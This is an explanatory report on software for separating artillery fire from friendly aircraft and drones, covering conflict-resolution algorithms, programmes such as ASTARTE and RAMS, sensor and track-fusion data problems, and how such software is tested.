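The battery's shell will fly for 60 s and land 15 km away, as in the earlier example. The drone, at an altitude of 1,600 m, is due to cross the line of fire 1.5 km from the gun, 6 s after the battery is ready to fire. One of the jets, flying at 200 m/s at an altitude of 5,000 m, is due to cross above the middle of the line 50 s after the battery is ready. The drone's protected volume extends 300 m in every direction. The jet's extends 2 km, the distance for fixed-wing aircraft in NATO's sample matrix.

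If the battery fires as soon as it is ready, the shell passes about 10 m below the drone. The shell does not endanger the jet, because it leaves that part of the sky 38 s after firing, before the jet's protected volume arrives at 40 s.

Software that considered only the shell and the drone would hold fire for 9 s to let the drone pass. That delay would create a conflict with the jet, because the shell would be in the jet's part of the sky from 31 s to 47 s and the jet's protected volume arrives at 40 s. If the jet is on an attack run and cannot change course, the battery has to wait until the jet has passed, and fires 38 s late.

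The software could move the drone instead. Suppose its operator can delay it only by ordering a standard full circle, which takes two minutes. If the software spots the conflict a minute ahead, the drone can start circling well short of the line. The battery then fires on time and endangers neither aircraft. The software has to check each proposed change against everyone in the area, including those not involved in the original conflict.

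A planner can do this on paper for three users, but the number of combinations grows quickly. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) gives a civil example in which a controller can assign an aircraft any of 72 headings, spaced 5° apart, and any of 20 heights. That makes 1,440 possible instructions for one aircraft and about 3 billion combinations for three. No computer can simulate them all in detail while the infantry wait, so every method has to leave most of them out.

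### Methods of finding an answer

Rule-based search tries the standard fixes an experienced controller would try. Kent and colleagues are developing a program of this kind, Agent Mallard, for British civil air traffic. It starts by giving each aircraft its most efficient route, ignoring the others, and simulates the next hour. When two aircraft come too close, it tries a fix from a ranked list, such as moving both onto parallel lanes or sending one up and the other down. It then simulates the whole sector again. If the fix has caused a new conflict, the program tries to fix that too. If it reaches a dead end, it goes back and tries a different fix, within a set search limit.

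The program accepts a plan only if the aircraft stay apart in several simulations, including ones with changes in the wind, slow responses from pilots, and a 15-minute loss of radio contact in which every aircraft follows its last instruction. The radio test would be useful for military drones, whose links an enemy may jam, but software would also have to simulate drones that turn for home when they lose their link.

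An accepted plan is therefore one that worked in the simulations. The search is limited, so it can fail to find a plan even when one exists. Evidence for Mallard itself is still slight. British controllers who walked through its logic found it similar to their own, and it resolved conflicts in simplified scenarios, but it has not yet had a full evaluation. Mallard also depends on fixed lanes, which keep the number of choices small. Military air corridors are similar, but a drone following an enemy vehicle will not stay in one.

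Optimisation turns the problem into a quantity to minimise and a set of limits that the answer may not break. A simple version is:

minimise Σ wᵢdᵢ, subject to |aᵢ(t) − aⱼ(t)| ≥ Dᵢⱼ for every pair i and j and every time t

Here dᵢ is the delay to user i, wᵢ is how much each second of that delay counts (its weight), and Σ adds up the weighted delays for all users. The second part is the separation condition from the previous section, with a minimum distance Dᵢⱼ that can differ from pair to pair. The quantity to minimise is called the objective function, and the limits are called constraints. Other constraints can cover fuel, turning speed and the latest time the shells would still be useful.

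Much of the difficulty comes from either-or choices, such as which of two users crosses a point first. Ten users form 45 pairs, and if each pair needs one such choice, there are about 35 trillion combinations. An exact solver can rule out large groups of them at once. If it finishes, it can prove that its answer is the best within its model, or that the model has no answer. A battery commander who learns that there is no answer knows that someone must accept more risk or give up part of a mission. But Kent and colleagues note that optimisation methods often struggle to keep up with crowded airspace. They can also produce routes that satisfy every constraint but look erratic to controllers, who then trust them less.

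A genetic algorithm is a quicker but less certain form of optimisation. It starts with many candidate plans, then repeatedly keeps those with the best scores and combines and alters them. Staff can stop it at any time and take the best plan so far. But it cannot prove that this plan is the best possible, and a conflict-free plan may exist even if the algorithm does not find one.

Hildum and Smith treat airspace capacity as a limited resource, like runway slots. Their planner assigns aircraft, weapons, and take-off and landing slots to a list of targets, each with a priority and a time window. On the first pass, it ignores conflicts and lays out every route inside one large box of airspace. Wherever two routes conflict, it divides the box into eight smaller ones, and keeps dividing until each conflict is confined to a small box or cluster of boxes. These boxes show where the airspace will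 be crowded. On the second pass, the planner builds the real schedule and shifts routes sideways around them.

The first pass lets the planner steer an early mission away from airspace that later missions will need. If the planner finds a complete schedule under the strict standard, no two protected volumes overlap, provided the aircraft keep to their planned speeds and stay within their margins. The schedule is not guaranteed to be the best available. The version Hildum and Smith describe also shifted routes without checking that the aircraft could fly the turns, and left that check to a possible later step.

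A learned policy does most of its computing in advance. Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, trained a neural network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulation and receives rewards for good results. The training covered about a million encounters, or three years of simulated flying. Once trained, the system could plan an avoidance route for the next 400 s in less than 60 ms. In more than 10,000 simulated encounters, it avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route 98% of the time. In most of the failures, the two aircraft started too close together.

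These encounters were simple by military standards. Each involved one other aircraft, which flew on without reacting, and the network had perfect information about both. A 2% failure rate is far too high for a system working alone, and Osipychev and colleagues concluded that theirs needs a separate safety layer. Adding one is easier because the network produces a list of waypoints, which conventional software can check before the aircraft follows them. With such a check, a poor suggestion would usually delay the aircraft instead of causing a collision. According to Kent and colleagues, more recent learned systems can handle many aircraft but remain hard to verify and tend to overload pilots with constant small corrections.

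### Command decisions inside the objective function

The weights in the objective function can determine which operation yields. In the jet example, the battery can fire 38 s late, or the drone can circle and lose two minutes. The table gives the total penalty for each option under two different weights on delayed fire, assuming that each second the drone loses adds 1 point.

| Answer | Delay | Cost if delayed fire costs 5 points a second | Cost if delayed fire costs 3 points a second |
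|---|---|---|---|
| Battery waits | 38 s | 190 | 114 |
| Drone circles | 120 s | 120 | 120 |

At 5 points the software sends the drone round in a circle, and at 3 points it tells the battery to wait, although the aircraft, distances and conflicts are the same. The answer changes at about 3.2 points. Measurements of the airspace can't show whether the value should be higher or lower than that, because it depends on how much danger the infantry are in, what the drone is watching, and how the commander compares the two.

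A programmer who leaves out the weights is still deciding how much each delay matters. Simply minimising total delay would give every second the same weight, and the battery would wait. Under this seemingly neutral rule, a second for infantry under fire counts no more than a second of a drone's flight.

So far the separation distances have been constraints that nobody may break. A commander might prefer to fire at once and risk hitting the drone. Suppose the chance of hitting it is 1 in 1,000 and the commander values the drone at 100,000 points. The expected loss is 100 points, less than either answer in the table, so the software would recommend firing. If the aircraft were a helicopter and the commander valued its crew and airframe at 10 million points, the expected loss would be 10,000 points, and the software would recommend waiting or moving the aircraft.

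NATO's sample matrix uses both approaches. Its ban on any risk to civil aircraft would be a constraint in an optimiser. To apply the matrix's rules for drones and military crews, the software would need data on whether troops were in contact and whether the right commander had agreed.

In *The Counterfire Conundrum*, Arrol, a US Army officer who has led the Army Joint Support Team, argues that the risks in such decisions are hard to quantify. He writes about counterfire, in which a battery tries to hit enemy guns before they move. Firing without regard to the airspace shifts most of the risk on the friendly side to aircrews, while holding fire leaves it with ground troops. In principle, staff could multiply the chance of each loss by the harm it would do, including the loss of what the unit would have contributed later, and choose the option with the lower result. Arrol argues that they cannot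 easily do so because nobody knows the future harm. He writes that any talk of acceptable risk raises the question "acceptable to whom and for what?"

This is a strong objection to treating the weights as facts, but a weaker one to writing them down, because a commander who tells the battery to wait also ranks one loss above another, just without a number. Written weights at least let an air commander see what an army programmer has assumed and object before the battle.

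Arrol proposes reducing the risk through planning and agreeing beforehand on how much remaining risk is acceptable. In the exercise Warfighter 21-04, staff of the US 1st Armored Division predicted where they would need counterfire and planned air routes that avoided those areas. The artillery could then regularly fire whenever the computer showed no violation of a coordination measure, because Air Force staff had accepted the remaining risk on behalf of the airspace control authority. Arrol reports that counterfire was significantly faster than the historical average, but gives no figures.

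He also proposes an automatic version, modelled on the gear that let early fighter aircraft fire a machine gun between the blades of a turning propeller. Software linked to every gun and aircraft would permit or block each shot within milliseconds, without human involvement. Commanders would have no time to weigh a drone against a platoon before each shot, so they would have to set the weights and limits in advance.

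A program's design can also determine which missions give way. Hildum and Smith's planner reserves airspace exclusively for each route it schedules, so missions scheduled later may have to go around. A learned policy's preferences come from the rewards used to train it, so a commander who wants a different balance during a battle normally cannot get it without retraining the policy.

In the method of Tekaslan and colleagues, someone explicitly gives one flight path priority, and the software moves the other aircraft. A shell's path is an extreme case of such a priority. In simulation, the software found a workable change for all 575 conflicts it met. Tekaslan and colleagues left for later study how much the priority delays the other aircraft.

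Commanders can also set priorities without an optimiser. DVIDS's *3rd Combat Aviation Brigade Innovates Airspace Management for Congested Battlespace* describes a plan with three colour-coded statuses that a US helicopter task force wrote for an exercise in April 2026. Green means no helicopters are due, and small drones may fly up to 500 ft (about 150 m). At amber, the drones must stay to the side of planned helicopter corridors. Red grounds all small drones and is only for emergencies or sudden changes of mission. This rule is cruder than an optimiser and may ground a drone that no helicopter would have come near. But a drone operator with no pilot training can remember it, and it depends less on radio contact that an enemy can jam.

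### ASTARTE

The US military has tried to automate conflict resolution in a research programme, Air Space Total Awareness for Rapid Tactical Execution (ASTARTE). DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, runs it with the Army and the Air Force. Programme manager Paul Zablocky complained in DARPA's announcement, *Real-time Airspace Awareness and De-confliction for Future Battles* (2020), that fixed corridors and spoken coordination often gave an enemy time to fire and move.

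DARPA chose the hardest case it could identify, the air above an army division within range of strong enemy air defences. It wanted algorithms that would predict conflicts and propose fixes, each with a level of risk. It also wanted cheap sensors to track aircraft, weapons and hazards such as balloons, and a virtual laboratory for experiments. The software was to feed each service's existing command systems, so nobody would need to buy a new common system.

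If the software attached a risk level to each fix, a commander could choose between a fast, riskier fix and a slower, safer one instead of accepting a single recommendation. The software would still select and rank the fixes it shows, so it would still do some of the weighing of speed against risk.

Raytheon won a first-phase contract worth $7.58 million in February 2021, according to Shephard Media's *Raytheon aids DARPA effort to improve battlefield airspace management*. Its software was called the Airspace Tactical Automation System, or ATLAS. In one early test, which the Air Force announced in September 2022, success meant that all the friendly air tracks sent from a base in Nevada had reached two systems at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, according to Shephard Media's *US battle labs assess AI-based programme for airspace deconfliction*. The test checked the data links that the software needs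 to resolve conflicts, but it provides little evidence of how well the software resolves them.

The simulated battle at Fort Leavenworth in late 2022 involved crewed and uncrewed aircraft, missiles, artillery and enemy fire. The developers connected ASTARTE to IMPACT, an Army software suite that merges the service's tools for mission planning and airspace control (Cooper, *Army demonstrates mission planning airspace control system from General Dynamics*). According to DARPA (2023), IMPACT sent ASTARTE a request for a flight path, with its start and end points, timing and permitted heights. ASTARTE's planner then found a route through or around the coordination measures, in both space and time, and sent it back.

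Zablocky said that the software created complex alternative routes in seconds. DARPA reported that it kept the friendly traffic apart, but published no figures on missed conflicts, false alerts or routes that pilots would have refused. The planner also handled only part of conflict resolution. As DARPA describes it, the planner rerouted aeroplanes and helicopters around the coordination measures. The request had already largely determined who would yield, because the aircraft had to fit around airspace that others held.

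After a joint field experiment, the software's developers wanted Air Force battle managers to be more involved in the work, according to Potomac Officers Club. By then the software could read the air tasking order, the airspace control order and data-link messages, and recommend ways to resolve a conflict.

At Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, soldiers and Air Force staff acted as a division's air-ground cell and used ASTARTE with a mix of simulated data and live data from Red Flag, a large air combat exercise. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force, Army Battle Labs work with DARPA on ASTARTE*, the programme's new manager, Mary Schurgot, said participants relied much less on their older systems than in previous tests. They also reported understanding the software better after changes to make its reasoning more visible. These results are encouraging, but relying more on the software helps only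 if its recommendations are good, and the Air Force did not report how good they were.

ASTARTE then appeared at two of the Army's large technology exercises, Project Convergence Capstone 4 in 2024 and Capstone 5 in 2025. At Capstone 5, Army and Air Force personnel used it during a mix of live and simulated attacks with artillery, jets and attack helicopters. The software generated possible responses to each conflict and showed each operator only the information relevant to their job. RTX (2025), Raytheon's parent company, claimed that this saved time and improved decisions compared with manual methods, but published no measurements.

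That announcement, from May 2025, appears to be the latest public account of ASTARTE, whose known record after five years of public work consists of demonstrations. The Air Force had earlier mentioned a strategy for passing the software to the two services. Neither service seems to have announced adopting it, and DARPA does not seem to have announced the programme's end.

### The Realtime Airspace Management Suite

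The Army has since promoted a different product, the Realtime Airspace Management Suite (RAMS). Its development began at Capstone 5, the exercise where Raytheon showed ASTARTE. The Army article *When Seconds Count* (Ballew, 2026) describes RAMS as a set of applications from several companies but does not name the companies, so it is unclear whether any of ASTARTE's code went into RAMS.

RAMS shows coordination measures, artillery missions, ground plans, flight corridors and units' reported positions on one screen, and makes predictions from the live data. It runs within Next Generation Command and Control, a new Army network that gives different applications access to the same data. The 4th Infantry Division tried successive versions of RAMS in the Ivy Sting series of exercises. The U.S. Army's *4th Infantry Division showcases Ivy Sting 4* reports that the division's commander said at Ivy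 Sting that he wanted helicopters and drones to operate safely without conflict.

In July 2026 the division used RAMS at Capstone 6, at Fort Irwin in California. Ballew reports that deconfliction took less than five minutes, down from over 45 for even a well-trained cell. If the figures are right, troops waiting for artillery could get it much sooner. The old procedure was slow largely because staff had to collect information from separate cells, so a shared screen could plausibly save most of that time even without sophisticated algorithms.

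The figures are hard to interpret, however. Ballew does not explain when timing started and stopped, how many aircraft and fire missions were involved, how many times the Army measured it, or whether both figures came from the same task. He also gives no error rate. A system could reach an answer in five minutes by finding good solutions faster, or by missing conflicts that a slower staff would have caught.

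An earlier statement by Major Walt Ange, head of the division's air-ground cell, adds to the uncertainty. He said in December 2025 that the new network had taken them "from minutes to, right now, seconds" (Washington Times, 2025). Seven months later the Army was describing a fall from 45 minutes to less than five. The two claims probably concern different tasks, perhaps a single check and a whole process of coordination. A drone flying at 40 m/s can travel 12 km in five minutes, so a clearance that took that long to arrange may already be out of date unless the software checks again just before the battery fires.

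It is also unclear how much RAMS resolves by itself. Ballew describes prediction and fast, physics-based analysis, but does not say whether the software proposes changes, which search method it uses or how it ranks one user's delay against another's. RAMS may suggest solutions, or mainly show conflicts clearly enough for staff to solve them.

Drones are the largest known gap. Ballew lists drones among the users the suite can plan for, but later says that adding drones and "launched effects" (small drones and munitions released from aircraft or vehicles) is still planned as the network matures. RAMS may therefore already handle some drone missions, but the 45-minute comparison does not show that it can manage a division's full drone traffic.

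Other software on the same network was also unfinished at the end of 2025. The Washington Times reported that the Artillery Execution Suite, a new program, could not yet calculate all the required missions. This matters for deconfliction because a shell's predicted path depends on the same firing calculation.

Ballew reports that the Army nevertheless plans to replace older airspace software with RAMS and let soldiers begin training on it. In *Army leaders* (2026), published three days after his article, the Army declared the wider network ready to extend across the force.

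### Research in China and Britain

Researchers at a unit of China's People's Liberation Army in Jinan are working on the same problem. *联合作战空战场中空域需求大数据冲突检测与消解模型* (张, 邱 and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that finds conflicts between requests for airspace in joint operations and proposes changes. Like the American JASMAD prototype, the model deals with planning, since it compares requested blocks of airspace instead of following aircraft in flight.

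The model adds a safety margin around each requested block, then checks for overlaps with a standard geometric test called GJK. In effect, the test subtracts every point in one shape from every point in the other. If any result is zero, the shapes share a point and the blocks overlap. To resolve the conflicts, the model combines cluster analysis, which groups similar items, with a genetic algorithm that searches for better arrangements.

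Zhang and colleagues report that the model worked in simulations with real data sets. The work shows that the Chinese military is interested in automating the resolution of conflicts as well as their detection, but it is not evidence that Chinese forces use such a system.

The British work on Agent Mallard is for civil aviation, and its lanes and safety standards would need major changes for use on a battlefield. Neither project shows whether British, Ukrainian or Israeli forces, or NATO's headquarters, have military software comparable to ASTARTE or RAMS.

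## The sensor and weapons data the software depends on

To predict a conflict between a shell and a drone, software needs data about both. Some of the data come from sensors and the rest from people, who may be busy, under fire or unwilling to reveal what they are doing. If a gunner enters the wrong firing position, the software will calculate a precise but incorrect path for the shell.

### What each user has to supply

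| User | Data | Use in deconfliction |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and drones | Position, intended route, performance, identity | Predicting the path and finding changes the aircraft can fly |
| Guns | Location, target, charge, time of flight, peak height, number of rounds | Calculating the shells' arc and how long it stays dangerous |
| Missiles | Route, area where the booster falls, behaviour after a failure | Protecting the planned path and the places where debris or a stray missile could go |
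| Air defences | Engagement zones, weapon control status | Showing where interceptors may fly and how freely crews may fire |

The software needs each aircraft's current position, its route to predict where it will be, and its limits of speed, turn and climb to work out how far it could stray. For a drone, the route should include what it will do if it loses its radio link. The software also needs the aircraft's identity, to match the aircraft on the screen to a particular plan and to a crew or operator whom staff can call.

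A shell's path depends on the propellant charge and firing angle as well as the locations of the gun and target. Crews choose how much propellant to load, which determines how fast the shell leaves the barrel. If it leaves at 550 m/s and the target is 15 km away, the crew can fire at either a low or a high angle. Ignoring air resistance, the low path peaks at about 970 m and takes 28 s, while the high path peaks at about 14,400 m and takes 109 s. A jet at 5,000 m is far above the low path but could be hit by a shell on the high one.

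The number of rounds determines how long the danger lasts. If a gun fires ten shells 15 s apart and each flies for 60 s, the last one lands 195 s after the first leaves the barrel. Software with data for only one round would reopen the airspace more than two minutes too early.

Units that launch missiles have to supply the data on them because others can seldom track the missiles in flight. NATO considers cruise missiles too fast, too manoeuvrable and too small on radar to track reliably, which rules out positive control. For launches at sea, NATO wants the coordinating officer to give the naval commander the missiles' entry points, corridors, altitudes, timing and targets. Many missiles launched from ships or the ground also soon drop a spent booster rocket, which lands well short of the target. A missile that fails may fly on, dive or destroy itself, and each outcome endangers a different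 part of the airspace.

Air defence units publish the zones in which they expect to fight. NATO's missile engagement zone is normally reserved for surface-to-air missiles, while a joint engagement zone contains both missiles and fighters. The units' weapon control status, which is how freely they may fire, can change while the zones stay the same. A ship's missile arc is a zone centred on the bearing of the target, so nobody can enter its direction into the software until the enemy appears. The arc is normally 10° wide and extends to the missile's maximum range. For a missile with a range of 100 km, the far end would be about 17 km across.

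### Where the data come from

The simplest source of an aircraft's position is the aircraft itself. In civil aviation, aircraft with ADS-B find their position by satellite navigation and broadcast it every half second, as Vinogradov, Minucci and Pollin (2019) explain in *Wireless communication for safe UAVs*. They report that ADS-B is unlikely to suit large numbers of drones, because their broadcasts could crowd the frequency. Self-reporting also misses any aircraft that has no transmitter or has switched it off.

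Radar can locate an object without any cooperation from it. It measures distance from the time an echo takes to return, and direction from where the antenna is pointing. But it needs a clear line of sight, which the Earth's curve limits even over flat ground. An antenna 10 m above the ground can detect a drone flying at 100 m only up to about 54 km away. If the drone descends to 30 m, the limit falls to about 36 km, and hills or buildings can reduce it much more.

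IFF identifies a friendly aircraft when its transponder answers a coded query. NATO's current standard is Mode 5, which replaced Mode 4, but some allies were still introducing it when NATO published its doctrine in March 2024. Denmark had not yet fitted it to all its air force and navy platforms and radars, and the Netherlands could not say when one of its main radars would be accredited.

A correct IFF reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may be broken, switched off or loaded with the wrong codes. NATO therefore says staff cannot rely on IFF alone and should look for at least one more source. Mode 5 has a "lethal interrogation", a query for use in the firing sequence. NATO allows it only as a safeguard against friendly fire and forbids crews to use it to decide whether a target is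 hostile.

Tactical data links let units share their data. Link 16, the best known, is a jam-resistant radio network on which aircraft, ships and ground posts exchange positions, tracks and orders in a standard format. NATO's message for requesting airspace includes a Link 16 reference number so that staff can send an urgent new zone to the network's users in real time. But a small drone is unlikely to carry a Link 16 terminal, so its operator has to learn of the zone some other way.

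The software needs aircraft's plans as well as sensor data because no sensor can measure intent. A radar may show a helicopter flying north at 60 m/s, but not that it will land in two minutes. The software takes these plans from the air tasking order, the airspace control order and units' own mission plans. NATO notes that the tasking order may omit some army helicopters as well as small drones when they fly low.

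Using several data sources helps most when they do not fail at the same time. When the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a friendly jet in 2024, both its IFF and its Link 16 had faults.

### How several reports become one track

A ground radar, a radar aircraft and a drone's own broadcast may all report the same drone. The software has to recognise that the reports describe one object, or the air picture will show three drones.

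The software first converts sensor reports to the same coordinates, height reference and clock. It then predicts where each existing track should be at the time of a new report, and draws a region called a gate around that prediction. A report inside the gate probably belongs to the track. If a report falls inside several gates, the software compares the possible pairings and chooses the most likely. A report outside every gate starts a tentative track, which the software confirms if more reports follow.

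Next, the software combines the measurements, giving more weight to the more precise one. If two independent measurements x₁ and x₂ have typical errors (standard deviations) of s₁ and s₂, the usual estimate is:

x = (x₁/s₁² + x₂/s₂²) / (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²)

For example, a radar with a typical error of 100 m may put the drone 1,000 m along a road, while the drone's broadcast, with a typical error of 20 m, puts it at 1,100 m. The combined estimate is about 1,096 m, with a typical error of just under 20 m. The radar barely improves the accuracy, but it confirms that the broadcast is plausible. If the two had differed by 1 km, something would almost certainly be wrong with one of them.

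The formula fails if the measurements are not independent. If two command posts pass on the same radar report and the software counts it twice, the calculated error falls from 100 m to 71 m without any new measurement. The software may then draw a protected volume that is too small.

Duplicate tracks appear when reports of one aircraft disagree too much to fit inside one gate. A radar misaligned by 1° misplaces an aircraft 60 km away by about 1 km. The air picture then shows two aircraft, and the battery may hold its fire for one that does not exist. Duplicates can be even more dangerous in air defence, because if only one track carries the IFF reply, the other looks like an unknown aircraft flying beside a friendly one.

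Tracks can also swap identities. When two helicopters cross close together, each one's next report may fall inside the other's gate, and the software may exchange their labels while still showing both positions correctly. If one helicopter was due to land, the software then predicts that the other will land, and a controller's instruction to turn may go to the wrong crew. A fresh IFF reply or self-report can correct the swap if the software checks it against the label.

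A track is lost when reports on an aircraft stop, perhaps because it has flown behind a hill. Software usually keeps moving the track along its last course for a while, then deletes it. Until then, its symbol may look as reliable as any other on the screen. Afterward, the airspace looks empty although the aircraft is still in it.

### Accuracy, age, completeness and authenticity

Data can be accurate but old, or recent but false, so software has to check these qualities separately.

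Accuracy is how close a report is to the truth at the moment of measurement. Height is a common source of error because altimeters measure air pressure, which falls by about 1 hectopascal for every 8 m of climb near sea level. If a pilot sets the altimeter for a sea-level pressure of 1,013 hectopascals and the real figure is 993, the aircraft is about 160 m lower than it reports. Firing software calculates a shell's height from the geometry of its path, so the shell's height does not have the same error. This mismatch alone would use up more than half of a 300 m margin. NATO tells planners to state which height and pressure references they are using, and to explain any buffer for changes in pressure.

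The age of a position report is the time since the position was measured. A drone flying at 40 m/s may have moved 800 m if its last report is 20 s old. A 300 m margin around its last known position would cover only 7.5 s of flight. For a jet at 200 m/s, a 2 km margin would cover 10 s.

Software can reduce the problem by assuming the drone has kept to its last course. But if the drone began a two-minute circle just after its last report, 20 s later it would be about 400 m from the predicted position, still outside the margin.

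Gaps of this length occur in real equipment. Vinogradov and colleagues compared radio systems that small civil drones could use to broadcast their positions. Measured gaps between updates reached 30 s for LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio system, and 33 s for APRS, which can reach about 20 km. The researchers' own method put a drone's coordinates in the name of a Wi-Fi network, which other drones could read without connecting. It gave updates every 0.1 to 0.8 s, but only over about 800 m. That might help two drones avoid each other, but a battery 15 km away would need a relay to receive the updates. These figures come from civil equipment in 2019. Military radios may do better, though enemy jamming would lengthen the gaps.

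A command post can also accidentally make old data look new by stamping each report with the time it arrived instead of the time of measurement. A position that spent 20 s in transit would then appear current.

Incomplete data may lack a whole aircraft or one line of a message. NATO's format for requesting a new zone requires the sender to identify the zone and the model of the Earth used for its coordinates. The sender decides whether the operation requires a start and end time. If the software receives no times, it can treat the zone as always active, which wastes airspace, or ignore the zone, which risks missing a conflict.

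Authenticity means that a report comes from the unit it names and that nobody has altered it. Standard ADS-B messages do not prove who sent them, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can broadcast an aircraft that does not exist. Mode 5 uses encryption to prevent this. An enemy can also imitate friendly behaviour, for instance by flying a drone along a friendly route at the expected height. NATO warns planners to limit opportunities for such imitation, and the risk is another reason to want a second source of identity.

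### Jamming, false positions and silence

Jamming masks a radio signal with noise. It can stop a drone from finding its position, cut the link the drone uses to report that position, or hide the drone from radar. NATO notes that friendly transmissions can also cause interference. Jamming often affects every receiver in an area, so many tracks may become outdated at once, just when staff most need to know where everyone is.

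Spoofing is harder to notice. An enemy transmits imitation satellite signals, and the drone calculates a false position from them. The drone may then send that position over a properly encrypted link, but encryption offers no protection because the message really does come from the drone. Radar or the drone's own motion sensors can reveal the error, but a small drone flying low may be out of radar coverage and have poor sensors.

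Friendly units also stay silent on purpose, because an enemy can locate a transmitter from its signal. NATO's airspace control orders can include a line at which aircraft switch off their IFF transponders on the way to a target, and another at which they switch them on again. Between the two lines, the software may have only the mission plan, and it will have no data on a silent unit that never shared its plan.

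One cautious response is to expand the protected volume as a position report ages, but for a drone that can fly at 40 m/s, a 300 m margin would have to grow to 2.7 km after a minute without a new report. Another is to return to procedural control and give the silent unit its own zone so it does not have to transmit.

### Formats, secrecy and intent

Even good data may not reach the software. Translating between the NATO and US versions of the airspace request takes more than renaming fields. NATO's version lets the sender give a zone's height above the ground, above sea level or as a flight level, which is based on a standard air pressure. The software needs terrain and weather data to compare zones whose heights are given in different ways. A translator also cannot supply information that the sender left out.

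Classification is a separate obstacle, because a secret network cannot simply accept a track from a top secret sensor when the track may reveal what the sensor can do. Major General Peter Huntley, who commands the US Marines' special operations forces, told a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in May 2026 that his command wants to combine top secret, secret and allied sensor data on one display and pass them to a wider network for directing fires (*To Receive Testimony on the United States Special Operations Command*, 2026). He said it was making progress but was "not there yet".

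Some units would rather not share their intentions even when the networks allow it. The principles in NATO's doctrine call for all airspace users to take part in planning, but also for security measures that deny an enemy critical information. Special forces have reason to worry that a leaked route could get a crew killed.

A partial solution is to share the volume of airspace without the reason for reserving it. In NATO's request message, the purpose of a zone is an optional field, so a unit can ask others to stay out without explaining why. The software then has enough data to detect a conflict but much less to resolve it, so someone with access to both plans has to decide whether the secret mission should yield to troops under fire.

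### The special operations data tool

During the 2026 war with Iran, Air Force Special Operations Command automated the transfer of secret threat data to aircrews. Its commander, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that a small team, formed for a different job, realised on the first day that MQ-9 Reaper drones and other aircraft were in danger. People took 20 to 30 minutes to get top secret intelligence to a cockpit or a drone's ground control station. The team instead used AI tools to lower the data's classification to secret and deliver the data "in two to three seconds from detect".

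An aircraft travelling at 100 m/s covers 120 km in 20 minutes and 300 m in three seconds. If Conley's figures are right, a warning sent through the old process could arrive long after the crew had flown past the threat, while the new process left them time to turn.

Conley also said that the command had data indicating that the tool had saved "a lot of aircraft" in 60 days. He did not give the data or explain how the command had estimated how many aircraft would otherwise have been lost. Iran had reportedly destroyed some 24 Reapers by then, according to Military Times. That number does not show whether the tool saved aircraft, since losses might have been higher without it. Conley also did not say how often the software gave false warnings or released secrets by mistake.

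The tool warns crews about enemy threats but does not separate friendly traffic. Its warnings can still affect that separation, because a crew that turns away from a missile battery leaves its planned route and may enter the path of friendly artillery fire. Deconfliction software would need the new route almost as quickly as the crew received the warning.

Conley described people as "on the loop" rather than involved throughout the process. This suggests that people supervise the software, which releases data unless someone stops it, but he did not explain what they check. They could hardly review each message in two or three seconds, but they could set rules in advance for what the software may release and examine samples afterwards.

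### Objects that nobody reports or senses

Software cannot separate traffic from an object that no one reports or senses. If someone suspects that such an object is present, they can draw a zone where it might be, and the software can keep aircraft out. Without a track or a zone, the software will find no conflict with the object.

Sensors can miss an incoming weapon entirely, as happened when an Iranian drone struck a US command post at Port Shuaiba, Kuwait, on 1 March 2026, killing six soldiers. An Army review found that no radar "or other defensive measures" had detected the drone, and no alarm sounded, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). Loudspeakers had announced the all-clear about 20 minutes earlier, and the soldiers had taken off their protective gear.

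The reason for the failure is still unclear. According to Anews' *Iranian drone that killed 6 US troops in Kuwait evaded air defenses* (2026), a person familiar with the findings said the drone was a jet-powered Shahed that dived vertically. Briefers told the families that its technology had been undetectable at the time. US forces in the region use overlapping ground sensors and satellites, according to Hindustan Times' *US sensors failed to detect jet-powered Iranian drone that killed 6 servicemen*, so a new type of drone may have evaded several of them. But one soldier told investigators he knew of no air defence at the port, which suggests coverage there may simply have been thin.

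Missing data and mistaken identity need different remedies. In an earlier attack, in January 2024, a drone killed three US soldiers at the Tower 22 base in Jordan. Early reports suggested that the defenders had mistaken it for a returning American drone. Shafaq News' *Low-flying drone likely undetected in Jordan attack on U.S. troops* describes a later assessment that it had probably flown too low to be detected. Better IFF might keep defenders from confusing two drones on a screen, but it cannot reveal a hostile drone that no sensor has detected.

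Both drones were hostile, so neither attack was a failure of deconfliction. But a friendly drone that no one had reported could be just as invisible to a battery about to fire. Software can at least mark the areas and altitudes its sensors do not cover, so that staff do not assume the airspace there is clear because the screen shows no aircraft.

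## How deconfliction software is tested and what the tests can show

Before a division lets software help clear its fires, it needs evidence that the software finds the conflicts that matter. Verification checks that the software meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification suits the job.

JASMAD, the Air Force prototype that compared zones, had a weakness in verification and another in validation. It made errors in measuring zones far from the equator, which a verification test using a zone in Norway would have exposed. It also left out buffers around zones by choice, and whether that suited combat planning is a matter of validation that more tests of the code would not settle.

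Deconfliction software is hard to validate when nobody has agreed what counts as a conflict. If it clears a shell that will pass 400 m from a drone, it has missed a conflict if the required distance is 1 km, but not if it is 300 m. Civil aviation has firm separation distances, but even there it was long uncertain how accurate conflict probes, programs that warn of future losses of separation, had to be. US controllers had used probes since the 1990s, but in 2012 Rein, Masalonis and colleagues were still trying to establish whether a valid standard existed for judging a probe's accuracy (*Separation Management*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)).

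### What testers measure

The two basic measures are missed conflicts and false alerts, and both are harder to count than they seem. Suppose the software has a drone's position badly wrong and predicts that a shell will meet the drone near the gun 6 s after firing, when the real conflict is near the target 48 s later. A simple count would include this as a correct alert, because a conflict was predicted and one existed. But staff who acted on the alert would address the predicted conflict near the gun instead of the real one near the target.

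In a NASA study of airliners, *Conflict Detection Performance Analysis for Function Allocation Using Time-Shifted Recorded Traffic Data*, Guerreiro, Butler and colleagues therefore required the predicted and real conflicts to match. The two conflicts had to begin within 120 s of each other, with each aircraft within 10 nautical miles (about 19 km) and 2,000 ft (about 600 m) of its predicted position. Otherwise the team counted both a false alert and a miss. Those limits suit airliners, but the mistake with the drone would still count as a correct alert under them. A test for artillery needs limits of a few seconds and a few hundred metres.

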